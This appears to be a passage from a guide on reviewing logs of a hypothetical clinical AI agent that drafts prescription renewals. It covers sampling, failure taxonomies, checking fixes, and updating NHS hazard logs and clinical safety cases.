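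The hypothetical practices could combine tiered review with random checks. A trained nurse would read the month's 1,000 flagged conversations and pass perhaps 60 to two pharmacists, who would rate them separately. A physician would settle disagreements. The pharmacists would also rate 50 of the 940 conversations the nurse had dismissed, mixed in with the others so that they couldn't tell which ones had been dismissed. If they found one unsafe conversation among the 50, the nurse had probably dismissed about 19 unsafe conversations that month.

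## How are patterns found across cases, and how is a fix checked?

Once reviewers at the hypothetical practices have confirmed a set of unsafe conversations, they look for cases with a common cause, because one change to the agent or its controls may prevent all of them. They can sort the cases into predefined categories, or group similar cases first and then name the groups.

### Starting from a fixed list

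A fixed list of failure types, or taxonomy, lets reviewers count the same things every month. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents that work in health records, has four types: data retrieval, clinical reasoning, action execution and documentation. Clinical reasoning accounted for most failures in nearly all the models. In the two models the researchers compared in detail, the usual action failure was that the agent wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. Reviewers of real logs could look for that failure, or for the three classes from the jAImes study, before they had seen an example.

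A taxonomy written for one task may not suit another. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-written explanations for people with cancer, points out that existing error schemes treat anything added to the source document as a mistake. These schemes would penalise good explanations, because patients need such additions to understand their treatment. The study instead used a scheme that records each error's type, scope and severity. The same problem would arise with the hypothetical agent, since adding "take it on the same day each week" to a message is helpful but adding "daily" is dangerous.

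Long lists of error types are harder to apply. For *MedError*, researchers collected 1,187 errors made by software that extracts clinical concepts from records, then had six language models sort them into 15 or 26 classes. The researchers found the task inherently difficult because telling similar classes apart takes medical knowledge and context. If reviewers split the methotrexate errors between "wrong frequency" and "unsupported detail", each count may look too small to matter.

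A fixed list also has no specific category for a failure that nobody thought of. Reviewers will file it under "other" or force it into the nearest category, so somebody should read the "other" cases regularly.

### Letting the categories emerge

In open coding, reviewers describe each failure in their own words and group the descriptions afterwards. Software can do something similar with thousands of texts. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups texts with similar embeddings, and a language model names each group from a small sample. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a security company's system that clusters every step an agent takes. The method is practical for millions of steps because no language model has to read each one.

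*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work together, shows how clustering can reveal types of failure that nobody listed in advance. A language model described what had gone wrong in 700 failed runs, using a prompt that suggested no failure types, and the descriptions were then clustered into 16 themes. Theme names had to describe observable behaviour, such as "moved without confirming layout", which ruled out vague labels such as "verification" that could have covered nearly everything. The researchers chose 16 because it was the smallest number at which each cluster was dominated by a single kind of task, and a different number would have produced different themes.

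Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. A correct weekly methotrexate draft and a wrong daily one differ by a single word and would probably fall into the same cluster. The same error with alendronic acid, a bone drug also often taken once a week, might fall into a different one. Clustering descriptions of the failures is therefore better than clustering whole conversations. The instructions in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) tell a language model to group failures by their mechanism, whatever the topic or wording, and to create a new category only when no existing one fits. A category such as "the agent supplied a frequency that the record lacked" would cover the error with both drugs.

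Clustering can also hide a rare failure. The algorithm will usually group an error that has happened only once with more common ones, even if that error could have killed the patient. Reviewers should look at severe cases individually before any clustering.

*CALLIOPE* (2026) includes a simple test of whether the conversations in a cluster share a theme. A language model receives several conversation summaries, all but one from the same cluster, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. If it does no better than guessing, the cluster probably has no common theme. Clinicians could take the same test, but a cluster may pass because every case concerns the same drug, such as methotrexate, even though the failures differ.

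Reviewers can find some patterns without either method. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes basic counts, such as conversation length, and searches for standard phrases such as "permission denied". Counting failed record searches at each practice might reveal a broken connection within minutes.

The two routes work well together. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) began with a list of errors that physicians and researchers drew up from experience. A language model, not limited to that list, then coded 1,000 sets, each containing a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's edited reply. A physician reviewed the categories from both sources together, and the team refined the result by coding another 100 messages by hand.

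Even a good taxonomy goes out of date as the agent and its patients change, which Dar acknowledges as a limitation of Taxi. When reviewers add a category, they should also reclassify the old cases, because otherwise the failure may seem to have started when the category was added.

### How many kinds of failure remain unseen?

Reviewers can estimate how much their categories leave out. They can use the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose the hypothetical practices find ten unsafe conversations in a random sample of 2,000, and four of the ten are each the only example of their type of failure. The chance that the next conversation shows a new type is about 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, about 38 of the 19,000 unflagged conversations each month would show a type missing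 from the sample.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure, and this limit remains valid however often a developer checks it. They designed it to help decide when to stop testing before release, and tried it on logs of coding agents. The method needs a rule for when two failures count as different types. They suggest, among other options, calling a failure new if the existing fixes would not address it. By that rule, mistaken daily doses of methotrexate and of alendronic acid are the same type of failure if one check for missing dose frequencies stops both.

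### Counting against a denominator

Suppose reviewers find ten unsafe conversations at one practice and four at another. If the first practice had 5,000 conversations and the second had 500, the rates are 0.2% and 0.8%, so the second practice has the bigger problem. This comparison is fair only if reviewers searched equally hard at both.

Collections of incidents can be very misleading without a denominator, such as the number of systems in use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports of failures and security weaknesses, most of them in AI agents. Where a generative system had itself acted, 8% of the reports about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this difference does not show an effect of autonomy. The two groups contained different kinds of reports.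 Of the 83 reports about assistants, 76 were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. More than half of the reports about autonomous systems described attacks or failures in real use, which nearly always involved harm. The registry also can't provide a failure rate for either group, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind were in use.

When reviewers look for a cause, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how common a feature is among successes as well as failures. Suppose 30 of 49 drafts with a wrong frequency came from records that listed no frequency. If 12,000 of the month's 20,000 records lacked one, about 30 would be expected by chance. If only 1,000 did, the error rate would be 3% in those records and 0.1% in the rest, a risk ratio of 30.

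A ratio of 30 is a strong lead, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Records without a frequency may belong mostly to new patients, whose records have other gaps too. Rerunning the cases with and without the frequency would help to separate its effect from that of the other gaps.

### Comparing versions, sites and patients

Most comparisons that the practices might make have a second possible explanation.

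| Comparison | A pattern worth finding | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model fills in missing frequencies more often | The screen works differently on the new model's text |
| Prompt change | Wrong drafts become rarer after a new instruction | The supplier updated the model in the same week |
| Site | One practice has more wrong drafts | Its pharmacist corrects more of them, so triggers flag more |
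| Language | The agent misses symptoms that patients describe in Polish | The judge is less accurate in Polish |
| Time of day | Evening conversations contain more errors | Different patients write in the evening |
| Patient group | Older patients receive more wrong doses | They take more drugs, so each conversation has more chances of error |

The problem in the first row can be large. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) calibrated a failure monitor on an agent that used one language model, then tested it on matched tasks with an agent that used another. The monitor did little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.527) and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After it was recalibrated on the second model's runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885. So after a model update, the hypothetical practices can't compare the number of flags with last month's until they have retested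 the screen. Comparing random samples from before and after the update avoids the problem, provided reviewers apply the same standard to both.

Measured rates in small groups can differ strikingly by chance. Dividing the conversations by six practices, two language groups and three age bands gives 36 groups. If 0.5% of conversations were unsafe in every group and reviewers read 50 from each, about eight of the samples would include at least one unsafe conversation. Those groups would have measured rates of at least 2%, four times the true rate. A report that listed only the worst groups would look alarming even though the agent was equally safe in all 36.

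The practices can limit this by choosing a few comparisons in advance and treating any others as leads to test on the next month's conversations. If a lead involves possible deaths, reviewers should read those cases at once instead of waiting for more data.

Reviewers also have to allow for patients who appear more than once. A patient who writes five times about the same wrong dose adds five conversations to the count but only one independent problem. For this reason, Noori and colleagues resampled whole patients instead of single records when they calculated the uncertainty in their MedLog pilot results.

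### Patterns in the MedLog pilots

The pilots in Bern and New York show what such comparisons can find. Both involved prediction models rather than language-model agents, so their results are not evidence of how often agents fail.

The Bern model predicts circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log did come in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. Doctors were already at the bedside then, so the team stopped notifying them of first-hour alarms. This rule could hide a real emergency, but it withholds only the notification, so reviewers could check the log for patients who deteriorated soon after a withheld alarm.

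Clinicians at the bedside could not see the second pattern. As the time since the last blood test rose from under two hours to over 22, the model's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly treats a recent test as a sign that clinicians are worried. A doctor could mistake the falling score for recovery when it only reflected old data. Researchers had anticipated this effect. An earlier test found it to be minor, but that test excluded moments when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

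The Bern log also contains a likely chance finding. When the researchers compared how accurately the model predicted circulatory failure in women and men in 18-day periods, the gap in AUROC once reached 0.311 and briefly set off a control-chart alarm. They attribute the spike to small groups, which is plausible because the whole pilot included only 64 women. But the model was also less accurate in women over the whole pilot (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.87). Small groups within one period don't explain that gap, and it still needs investigation.

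The New York model predicts which patients will miss appointments, and its log covers 791,319 people. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.646. As a control, the researchers repeated the calculation for randomly chosen days without severe weather.

The model also underestimated missed appointments in the evening, predicting 31.7% when patients missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so an overall average would have hidden this error. The hour may not be the cause, because women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of the others, and the model had learned mainly from daytime clinics.

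### Hyperscribe: from complaints to new versions

Canvas Medical, an American health record software company, has published an account of how it found failures in an AI agent, changed the agent and tested the changes. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a visit and turns the conversation into structured entries in the patient's chart. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 pieces of feedback that clinicians wrote between September and December 2025. The most common theme, with 42 pieces, was that the agent failed to produce the right chart entries, for example by writing a treatment plan of only one sentence.

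In eight entries, clinicians complained that Hyperscribe had confused the speakers. One patient had talked about her father's psychiatric problems, and the note recorded them as hers. Hyperscribe logs each stage of its work separately, so the developers could trace the fault to vague instructions for recognising speakers. They rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling people apart. Such complaints then dropped to two. Because the developers made both changes, the feedback can't show which one helped.

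Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues regard this as evidence that their process works. The change is encouraging, but these figures are shares of the feedback, not errors per visit, and the paper gives no monthly totals. The smallest counts that fit the percentages are 11 error reports among 14 entries in September and six among 20 in December. With those counts, if clinicians had used Hyperscribe for 550 visits in September and 300 in December, they would have reported errors in 2% of visits in both months.

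The feedback was also voluntary, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it came from early adopters and may overrepresent the most engaged users. The figures would have looked better if clinicians had stopped reporting errors or stopped using Hyperscribe.

The company also ran seven versions on the same 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. For each case, clinicians wrote two scoring rubrics and a language model wrote a third. Each version produced ten notes per case, which a language model scored against the rubrics.

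| Version, by its main change | Median score | A quarter of scores were at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Structured output format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by note section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

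The median rose from 84% to about 95%, and almost all of the gain came when the developers switched to newer foundation models, the general-purpose language models that Hyperscribe runs on. The three earlier changes had not changed the median. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than changes to prompts or output format alone. The overall gain therefore can't be credited to the fixes that followed clinicians' complaints.

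Those fixes may have worked even though the scores stayed flat, because completely removing a fault that affects 2% of cases would barely move the median of all 823. The developers would have learned more from the cases in which Hyperscribe had confused the speakers than from a score for the whole benchmark. They could also have run the new models with the old instructions, and the old models with the new ones, to separate the effects of the two changes. Canvas Medical funded the work and its staff carried out the analysis, so an outside test would be valuable.

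### Checking whether a fix worked

Before the hypothetical practices tell the agent to draft nothing when a record lacks a dosing frequency, they should confirm that its error on such records recurs. A group of similar failures in a log may be a coincidence, so *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that repairs small language models in use, tests the live model on suspected weaknesses.

After the change, the team replays the conversations that failed, using the search results stored in the log instead of the live record. It has to replay each one many times because the model's answers vary. If the old agent wrongly wrote "daily" once in 20 attempts, it would still produce ten correct drafts in a row about 60% of the time. The team would need 59 in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

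The team next tests the agent on close variants of the cases used to write the fix, because the agent may have stopped making the error only in those exact cases. The variants could include other weekly drugs, a frequency hidden in a hospital letter, and a patient who insists that she takes methotrexate every day. Some should have a clear frequency on record, to show whether the agent now refuses renewals it should draft. Ideally, someone other than the author of the fix writes the variants.

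The team then runs its regression set, older cases used to check whether the change has broken something else. In Taxi, developers can turn each past fix into an automatic check that fails if the old pattern returns. For a clinical agent, such checks have to cover the steps as well as the result. Ghafouri examined 587 unaltered runs that a benchmark's grader had accepted and found nine in which the agent was right to order nothing but had not retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. A check that looks only for "weekly" in a methotrexate draft would likewise pass an agent that had guessed the dosing frequency.

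After release, reviewers sample real conversations again. The practices could introduce the change at three of the six sites first, ideally chosen at random. Reviewers could then compare the two groups in the same season and with the same screen, which comparing this month with last month can't guarantee.

The number of conversations reviewers need to read depends on how common the error was before the fix. The hypothetical agent has 100 methotrexate conversations a month across all sites. If 4% of them had contained a wrong frequency, a month without the error would occur less than 2% of the time if the fix had changed nothing. If the old rate was 1%, such a month would occur 37% of the time, and reviewers would need about 300 error-free conversations, or three months' worth with the fix in place everywhere.

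Reviewers should also count the renewals that the agent now passes to staff. If these wait several days and patients run out of medicine, the fix has replaced one hazard with another. Pioneer Agent automatically returns to the previous version when a change makes results worse. The practices could restore the previous version by hand if they agree before release how many delayed renewals or new errors would be too many.

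## How does a finding change the clinical safety case?

The clinical safety case is still out of date after a software change stops the hypothetical agent from drafting renewals for records that list no dosing frequency, because the practices wrote it before anyone knew that the agent could invent a frequency. Somebody has to find the part that the near miss contradicts, correct it, and decide whether the rest still justifies using the agent.

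### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the hypothetical agent, the claim would be that it drafts renewals safely at the six practices, and the evidence would be 2,000 correct drafts in the manufacturer's tests. The argument has to explain why the test results apply to those practices. If every test record listed a frequency but many real records don't, the results can be accurate and still fail to support the claim.

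Aftab (2025) notes in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a University of York doctoral thesis, that early safety cases often contained too much text to manage. Researchers at York therefore developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Element | Shape | Example for the hypothetical agent |
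|---|---|---|
| Goal, a claim | Rectangle | The agent is acceptably safe for drafting renewals |
| Context, the conditions under which the claim applies | Rounded rectangle | Repeat prescriptions at six practices, with a pharmacist checking every draft |
| Strategy, the way a goal divides into smaller goals | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in the hazard log |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | The practices control the risk of a wrong frequency in a draft |
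| Solution, a piece of evidence | Circle | Test results for the software check |
| Undeveloped goal, a claim with no support yet | Rectangle with a small diamond beneath | The pharmacist still catches errors at the end of a long day |

Because the strategy divides the main claim by hazard, each entry in the hazard log has its own branch. When a finding undermines a piece of evidence, a reviewer can follow the branch upwards to every claim that relied on that evidence.

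Aftab built such a tree for a prototype agent that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. The prototype uses a smaller model, rather than a large language model, to extract the woman's weight and stage of pregnancy from her messages. Ordinary software then multiplies her weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. Aftab used guide words such as "less" and "other than" to ask how each message in the conversation could go wrong. Using "other than", Aftab identified the case of a woman who gives her weight in pounds. If she weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms) and is in her third trimester, the formula gives 63 units a day, but an agent that took 154 as kilograms would tell her to take about 139.

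The safety case lists several controls for this hazard, including a prompt that asks for kilograms and a step in which the woman confirms her details. All of them could fail on the same case. A woman who thinks in pounds may well confirm "154", and a check for implausible values would let it through because some people weigh 154 kilograms. Aftab therefore added a goal that the model should recognise when it is unsure. The prototype could not do this, so Aftab marked the goal as undeveloped in the diagram, where readers can see that the argument is incomplete.

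A care organisation needs its own safety case even when a regulator has already approved the product. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of the Paige Prostate Suite at an NHS hospital. The software marks and grades suspected cancer on images of biopsy slides, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis. The hospital insisted on removing patients' identities before the images went to Paige, so a result could be matched to the wrong patient. To reduce that risk, its IT staff created a unique link for each patient. Jia and colleagues judged that the link roughly offset the risk added by the extra step, leaving the overall risk unchanged. The manufacturer could hardly have assessed this hazard in advance, because it arose from one hospital's own rules.

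### What the English standards ask for

Under DCB0129 the manufacturer assesses the product, and under DCB0160 the deployer assesses its use in a particular service. Each keeps a hazard log, appoints a clinical safety officer and writes a clinical safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence at a given point, such as a release. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists the officer's possible tasks, which include running or overseeing hazard workshops and evaluating the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted. If the agent counts as a medical device, its manufacturer may also need to add the finding to the risk management file it keeps under the international standard ISO 14971. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* distinguishes this file from the NHS documents.

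Both standards continue to apply after release. The manufacturer has to collect safety concerns and incidents reported by its customers, and the deployer has to collect those reported by its own staff. Each has to judge whether any of them undermine its safety case, correct those that do, and keep a record. Some organisations set this out in a local procedure. For example, Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) has a section on post-deployment monitoring and incident management.

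These duties mostly concern problems that somebody has reported. Gigiu (2025) adds in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that neither standard defines how a hazard log or safety case should record evidence of model drift, a change in a model's performance over time. A deployer can therefore meet the requirement with a good complaints process, without ever sampling the agent's logs.

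The team rates a risk by combining the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. Aftab reproduces a matrix used in the NHS, and the guidance for the two standards suggests the same categories.

| Severity of harm | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
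| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A risk scored 1 needs no action. A risk scored 2 is acceptable if reducing it further would be impractical or would cost more than it is worth. A risk scored 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. At 4 the team must eliminate or control the hazard, and at 5 the risk is unacceptable.

The categories are words, so two careful people can rate the same hazard differently. The hypothetical practices should write down what they mean by each category, for instance that "very low" means less than one harmed patient expected in ten years. They may also choose a different scale, such as the three levels of likelihood and four of severity that Jia and colleagues used.

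### Updating the hazard log

Before the near miss, the hypothetical hazard log listed "wrong dose in a drafted renewal" with two controls: a software check that the dose is within the usual range, and the pharmacist's check. The practices rated the harm as major and its likelihood as very low, which gave a score of 2.

The clinical safety officer first decides whether the near miss belongs under this entry. The agent got the 10 mg right but invented the frequency, which is a wrong dose in the broad sense but may need different controls. She opens a new entry, "draft contains a frequency that the record does not support", and links it to the old one. Jia and colleagues similarly replaced a general hazard from Paige's development (wrong measurement or grading of a cancer) with four more specific ones. She also opens an entry for wrong doses in messages to patients, which the pharmacist never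 sees.

Next the officer compares the listed controls with what happened. The range check let the draft through because 10 mg is an ordinary dose of methotrexate and the software did not check the frequency. Only the pharmacist stopped the error. The old rating was based on two controls, but only one could work against this hazard, so the officer raises the likelihood of harm from very low to low, which changes the score to 3.

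The practices also need to reassess the severity. In the guidance for the English standards, one death is major and several deaths are catastrophic. Aftab notes that a flaw in an automated system can affect every user who triggers it, whereas a clinician's slip usually affects one patient. If the practices find it credible that the agent could kill several people before anyone noticed, the severity is catastrophic. Even at low likelihood, the risk then scores 4, and they have to control the hazard instead of merely justifying it.

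The team then adds two controls. The software will not create a draft when the record has no dosing frequency, and a fixed rule will block any methotrexate draft for daily use. Jia and colleagues check where controls act using a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right limit the harm if it occurs. The only control that worked in the methotrexate error was on the right, whereas the new ones act before a draft reaches the pharmacist.

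The officer should not lower the rating on the day the controls go live, because the team does not yet know how well they work.

| | Before the near miss | After the review | Controls added | After testing and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that can stop a wrong frequency | Range check and pharmacist (assumed) | Pharmacist | Refusal to draft, daily-dose rule, pharmacist | The same three |
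| Severity | Major | Major | Major | Major |
| Likelihood of harm | Very low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last column applies only if the replayed cases and the samples after release support it. The final score matches the original, but it now depends on tested controls. The hazard log should preserve this history. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring and tracks updates with version control or timestamps. The officer then issues a new version of the clinical safety case report that lists the claim that changed, the evidence behind it and anything still unresolved.

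Finally, the practices send the manufacturer the agent's version, the search result, the draft and the correction, without the patient's identity. The manufacturer has to check whether the error occurs elsewhere, update its own hazard log and safety case, and warn its other customers. Some of them may be practices without a pharmacist, where the same draft would go straight to a clinician with 40 other drafts to approve that morning.

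### The agent failed and the control held

A near miss shows that the agent made an error and that a control stopped it, but people can easily record only one of these facts. A manufacturer might count the methotrexate case as proof that human oversight works, while the practice's staff might see only a dangerous product. The safety case needs both facts, in separate branches, because they concern different claims.

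Each claim also has its own rate. Suppose that all of the 125 unsafe conversations estimated for one month contained unsafe drafts, and that the pharmacist catches 95% of unsafe drafts. About six a month then get past her:

125 × (1 − 0.95) = 6.25

If a clinician catches 95% of an agent's 120 or so errors, about six get past her. Some of the six will do no harm, because she, the dispensing pharmacist or the patient notices them later. If she caught 90%, about 12 would get past her, the same number as if the agent made twice as many errors and she still caught 95%.

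Reviewers cannot work out the agent's error rate, or the catch rate of the clinician who checks its drafts, from the number of corrections in the log. If she corrects 119 drafts in a month, the agent may have written 125 unsafe ones, of which she missed six, or 238, of which she missed half. To estimate the agent's error rate, reviewers need a random sample of drafts as they were before she saw them; for her catch rate, they need a set of drafts known to be unsafe and a count of how many she corrected.

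They could find unsafe drafts that she approved by having a second pharmacist recheck a sample of her approvals, though few in the sample would be unsafe. A quicker way is to seed her queue with drafts that contain known errors. These drafts should be for fictitious patients, and software must stop any of them from reaching a pharmacy. If she caught 57 of 60 seeded errors, her measured catch rate would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 98%. At those rates, she would miss between two and 17 of 125 unsafe drafts. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the test probably overestimates her catch rate.

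Jia and colleagues did not measure how often clinicians stopped the software's errors from harming patients. They rated how likely the software was to make each error, not how likely the error was to cause harm. They state that clinicians are "highly effective" at stopping harm, but acknowledge that they could not assess how well the pathologists worked as a control. They describe three patients for whom the software made mistakes, such as marking a benign area as cancer, but they had too little data from routine use to determine how often such mistakes occurred.

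Jia and colleagues describe a hazard in which the software correctly reports cancer on a slide but highlights a harmless spot. In an earlier study, a pathologist who saw such a result changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. Paige later added a map of all the suspicious tissue. Jia and colleagues then rated the hazard's severity as negligible because pathologists in the hospital had still found the cancer. That rating relies on the pathologists' vigilance, although the published ratings are meant to describe the risk before clinicians intervene. Jia and colleagues accept that they would have to raise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

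A control like this can weaken even if no one changes it. If one pharmacist checked all 20,000 hypothetical drafts over 21 working days, she would see about 950 a day. At half a minute each, that would take nearly eight hours. A catch rate of 95% would be surprising under those conditions. In the simulations at MedStar, three-quarters of physicians missed an error in an AI-written draft.

Trust, like fatigue, can make a pharmacist check drafts less closely. With 125 unsafe drafts in 20,000, the pharmacist sees about 159 sound drafts for each unsafe one, and each sound draft adds a little to that trust. Jia and colleagues expect that repeated agreement with the software could make pathologists less critical. Paige hides its result until the pathologist clicks a button, so the pathologist can form a view first. For high-risk drugs, the hypothetical practices could ask the pharmacist to enter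 the frequency from the patient's earlier prescriptions before the draft appears.

Improving the agent might make the pharmacist's review less effective. If a new version halved the unsafe drafts to about 62 a month, but the pharmacist relaxed and caught only 85% of them, she would miss about nine a month instead of six. A safety case based only on the agent's lower error rate would still show an improvement.

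### Thresholds tied to claims

Safety performance indicators are meant to keep practices from collecting such numbers for years without changing any decision. Each indicator consists of a measure, a threshold, and the claim in the safety case that would be false if the measure crossed the threshold. The idea is central to UL 4600, an American safety standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, and to the work of Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led its drafting.

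A safety performance indicator differs from an ordinary performance figure, such as the 119 drafts the pharmacist corrected, because it tests a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the pharmacist catches at least 95% of unsafe drafts, a month in which the pharmacist misses too many seeded errors could contradict it. According to Koopman, a crossed threshold means that the safety case contains an error, even if nobody has been hurt, and somebody has to find out why the team believed the claim. The team may have to repair the argument as well as the agent.

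UL 4600 does not set numbers for clinical agents. The thresholds below are examples for the hypothetical practices.

| Claim | Monthly measure | Review | Restriction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes few unsafe drafts | Unsafe drafts in a random sample of 400 | 5 or more | 8 or more | 12 or more |
| The pharmacist catches at least 95% of unsafe drafts | Seeded errors missed out of 60 | 6 or more | 9 or more | 15 or more |
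| No patient receives methotrexate with a wrong frequency | All methotrexate conversations, about 100 | One wrong draft, caught | Two wrong drafts, caught | One wrong prescription issued |
| Reviewers would notice if the agent became less safe | Share of planned reviews completed | Below 95% | Below 80% | Below 50% |

A finding can lead to a review, a restriction or a suspension. In a review, the clinical safety officer investigates within a few days while the agent keeps working. Under a restriction, the agent might stop drafting prescriptions for high-risk drugs, or a second pharmacist might check its drafts. In a suspension, the agent is turned off until the cause is known and the safety case has been revised.

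The thresholds have to allow for chance. A pharmacist who catches 95% of errors on average would still miss six or more of 60 seeded errors about one month in 13, which is tolerable if the only consequence is a review. If her rate fell to 85%, she would miss at least six in about nine months out of ten. The thresholds for methotrexate are much stricter, because a patient could die while the practice waited for statistical certainty. The last row covers the measurements themselves, because a practice that stopped reviewing would never cross any of the other thresholds.

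The practices should agree before release on these numbers and on who has the authority to act on them. Otherwise they will be discussing whether eight unsafe drafts are too many when turning off the agent is most inconvenient. They also need enough staff to write renewals by hand during a suspension.

### How much a year without errors is worth

Suppose the new controls go live, and over the next year reviewers read all 1,200 methotrexate conversations and find no wrong frequency in any draft. By the rule of three, this supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 400 such conversations would produce a draft with a wrong frequency. But the practices already had reason to trust the controls, which apply a simple rule that had passed its tests. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and other researchers associated with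 City, University of London, developed it for safety-critical software.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible error rate, which nobody could justify here. The conservative version needs only a single statement, for example that after testing the team is 80% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the claim.

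If the claim is that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the least favourable case is easy to describe. Where the team is right, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst value its belief allows. Where it is wrong, the rate is just above 1 in 1,000, low enough to produce no errors for a long time. Write θ for the starting confidence, ε for the rate the team believes in, b for the rate it wants to claim and n for the number of conversations without an error. The confidence afterwards is then at least:

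θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and n = 1,200, the year without errors raises the team's confidence from 80% to 92%. If it had started at 50%, it would have reached only 75%. To get from 80% to 95%, the team needs about 1,730 conversations without errors, which would take a little over 17 months. Under the rule of three, which leaves out the test results, the team would need about 3,000 conversations without errors, or two and a half years, to make the same claim.

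If reviewers found just one wrong draft among the 1,200, the same two rates would give a confidence of about 54%, well below the starting point.

The calculation is conservative about everything except the starting confidence, which remains a judgement. If the 80% came from the people who wrote the fix, the 20% left for doubt may be too small. The conversations also have to come from the same version of the agent and from similar patients. After the supplier changes the model, the practices would have to justify carrying over any confidence gained from earlier conversations, and the safest assumption is that none carries over.

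What counts as an error also matters. If the pharmacist corrected 20 of the agent's draft prescriptions in a year, the agent made errors that year even if no patient received a wrong prescription. That record supports the claim that the agent and the pharmacist are safe together, but it does not support moving the pharmacist to other work.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, not long after its safety case was completed, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they had left many hazards open or unclassified.

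Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised the safety case method. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which is confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. A well-drawn diagram may make the problem worse if it makes a weak argument look like a proof.

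The two York examples show how this could happen, although the gaps are visible in both. In the published safety argument for the Paige software, all five of the lowest-level goals are undeveloped. Jia and colleagues leave the evidence to the wider evaluation and the local safety teams, so the diagram currently gives only the structure of an argument. Two of the seven co-authors had worked for Paige. In Aftab's insulin example, one label refers in the list of requirements to testing the dose calculation, but in the argument to rejecting implausible weights. A reader who followed that link would find evidence for a different claim.

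Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, centre them on the system's risks, and have people who know the system write them. Others reply to Leveson that looking for hazards and arguing about safety are compatible, and that a team can appoint someone to attack the argument and record each objection beside the claim it threatens. GSN also has a symbol for a missing part of the argument, and Aftab uses it honestly to mark an undeveloped goal. Aftab also applied the method to an agent that phones NHS patients after cataract surgery, but interviewed only three participants for their opinions of the result. There is little evidence that safety cases reduce harm more than other methods do.

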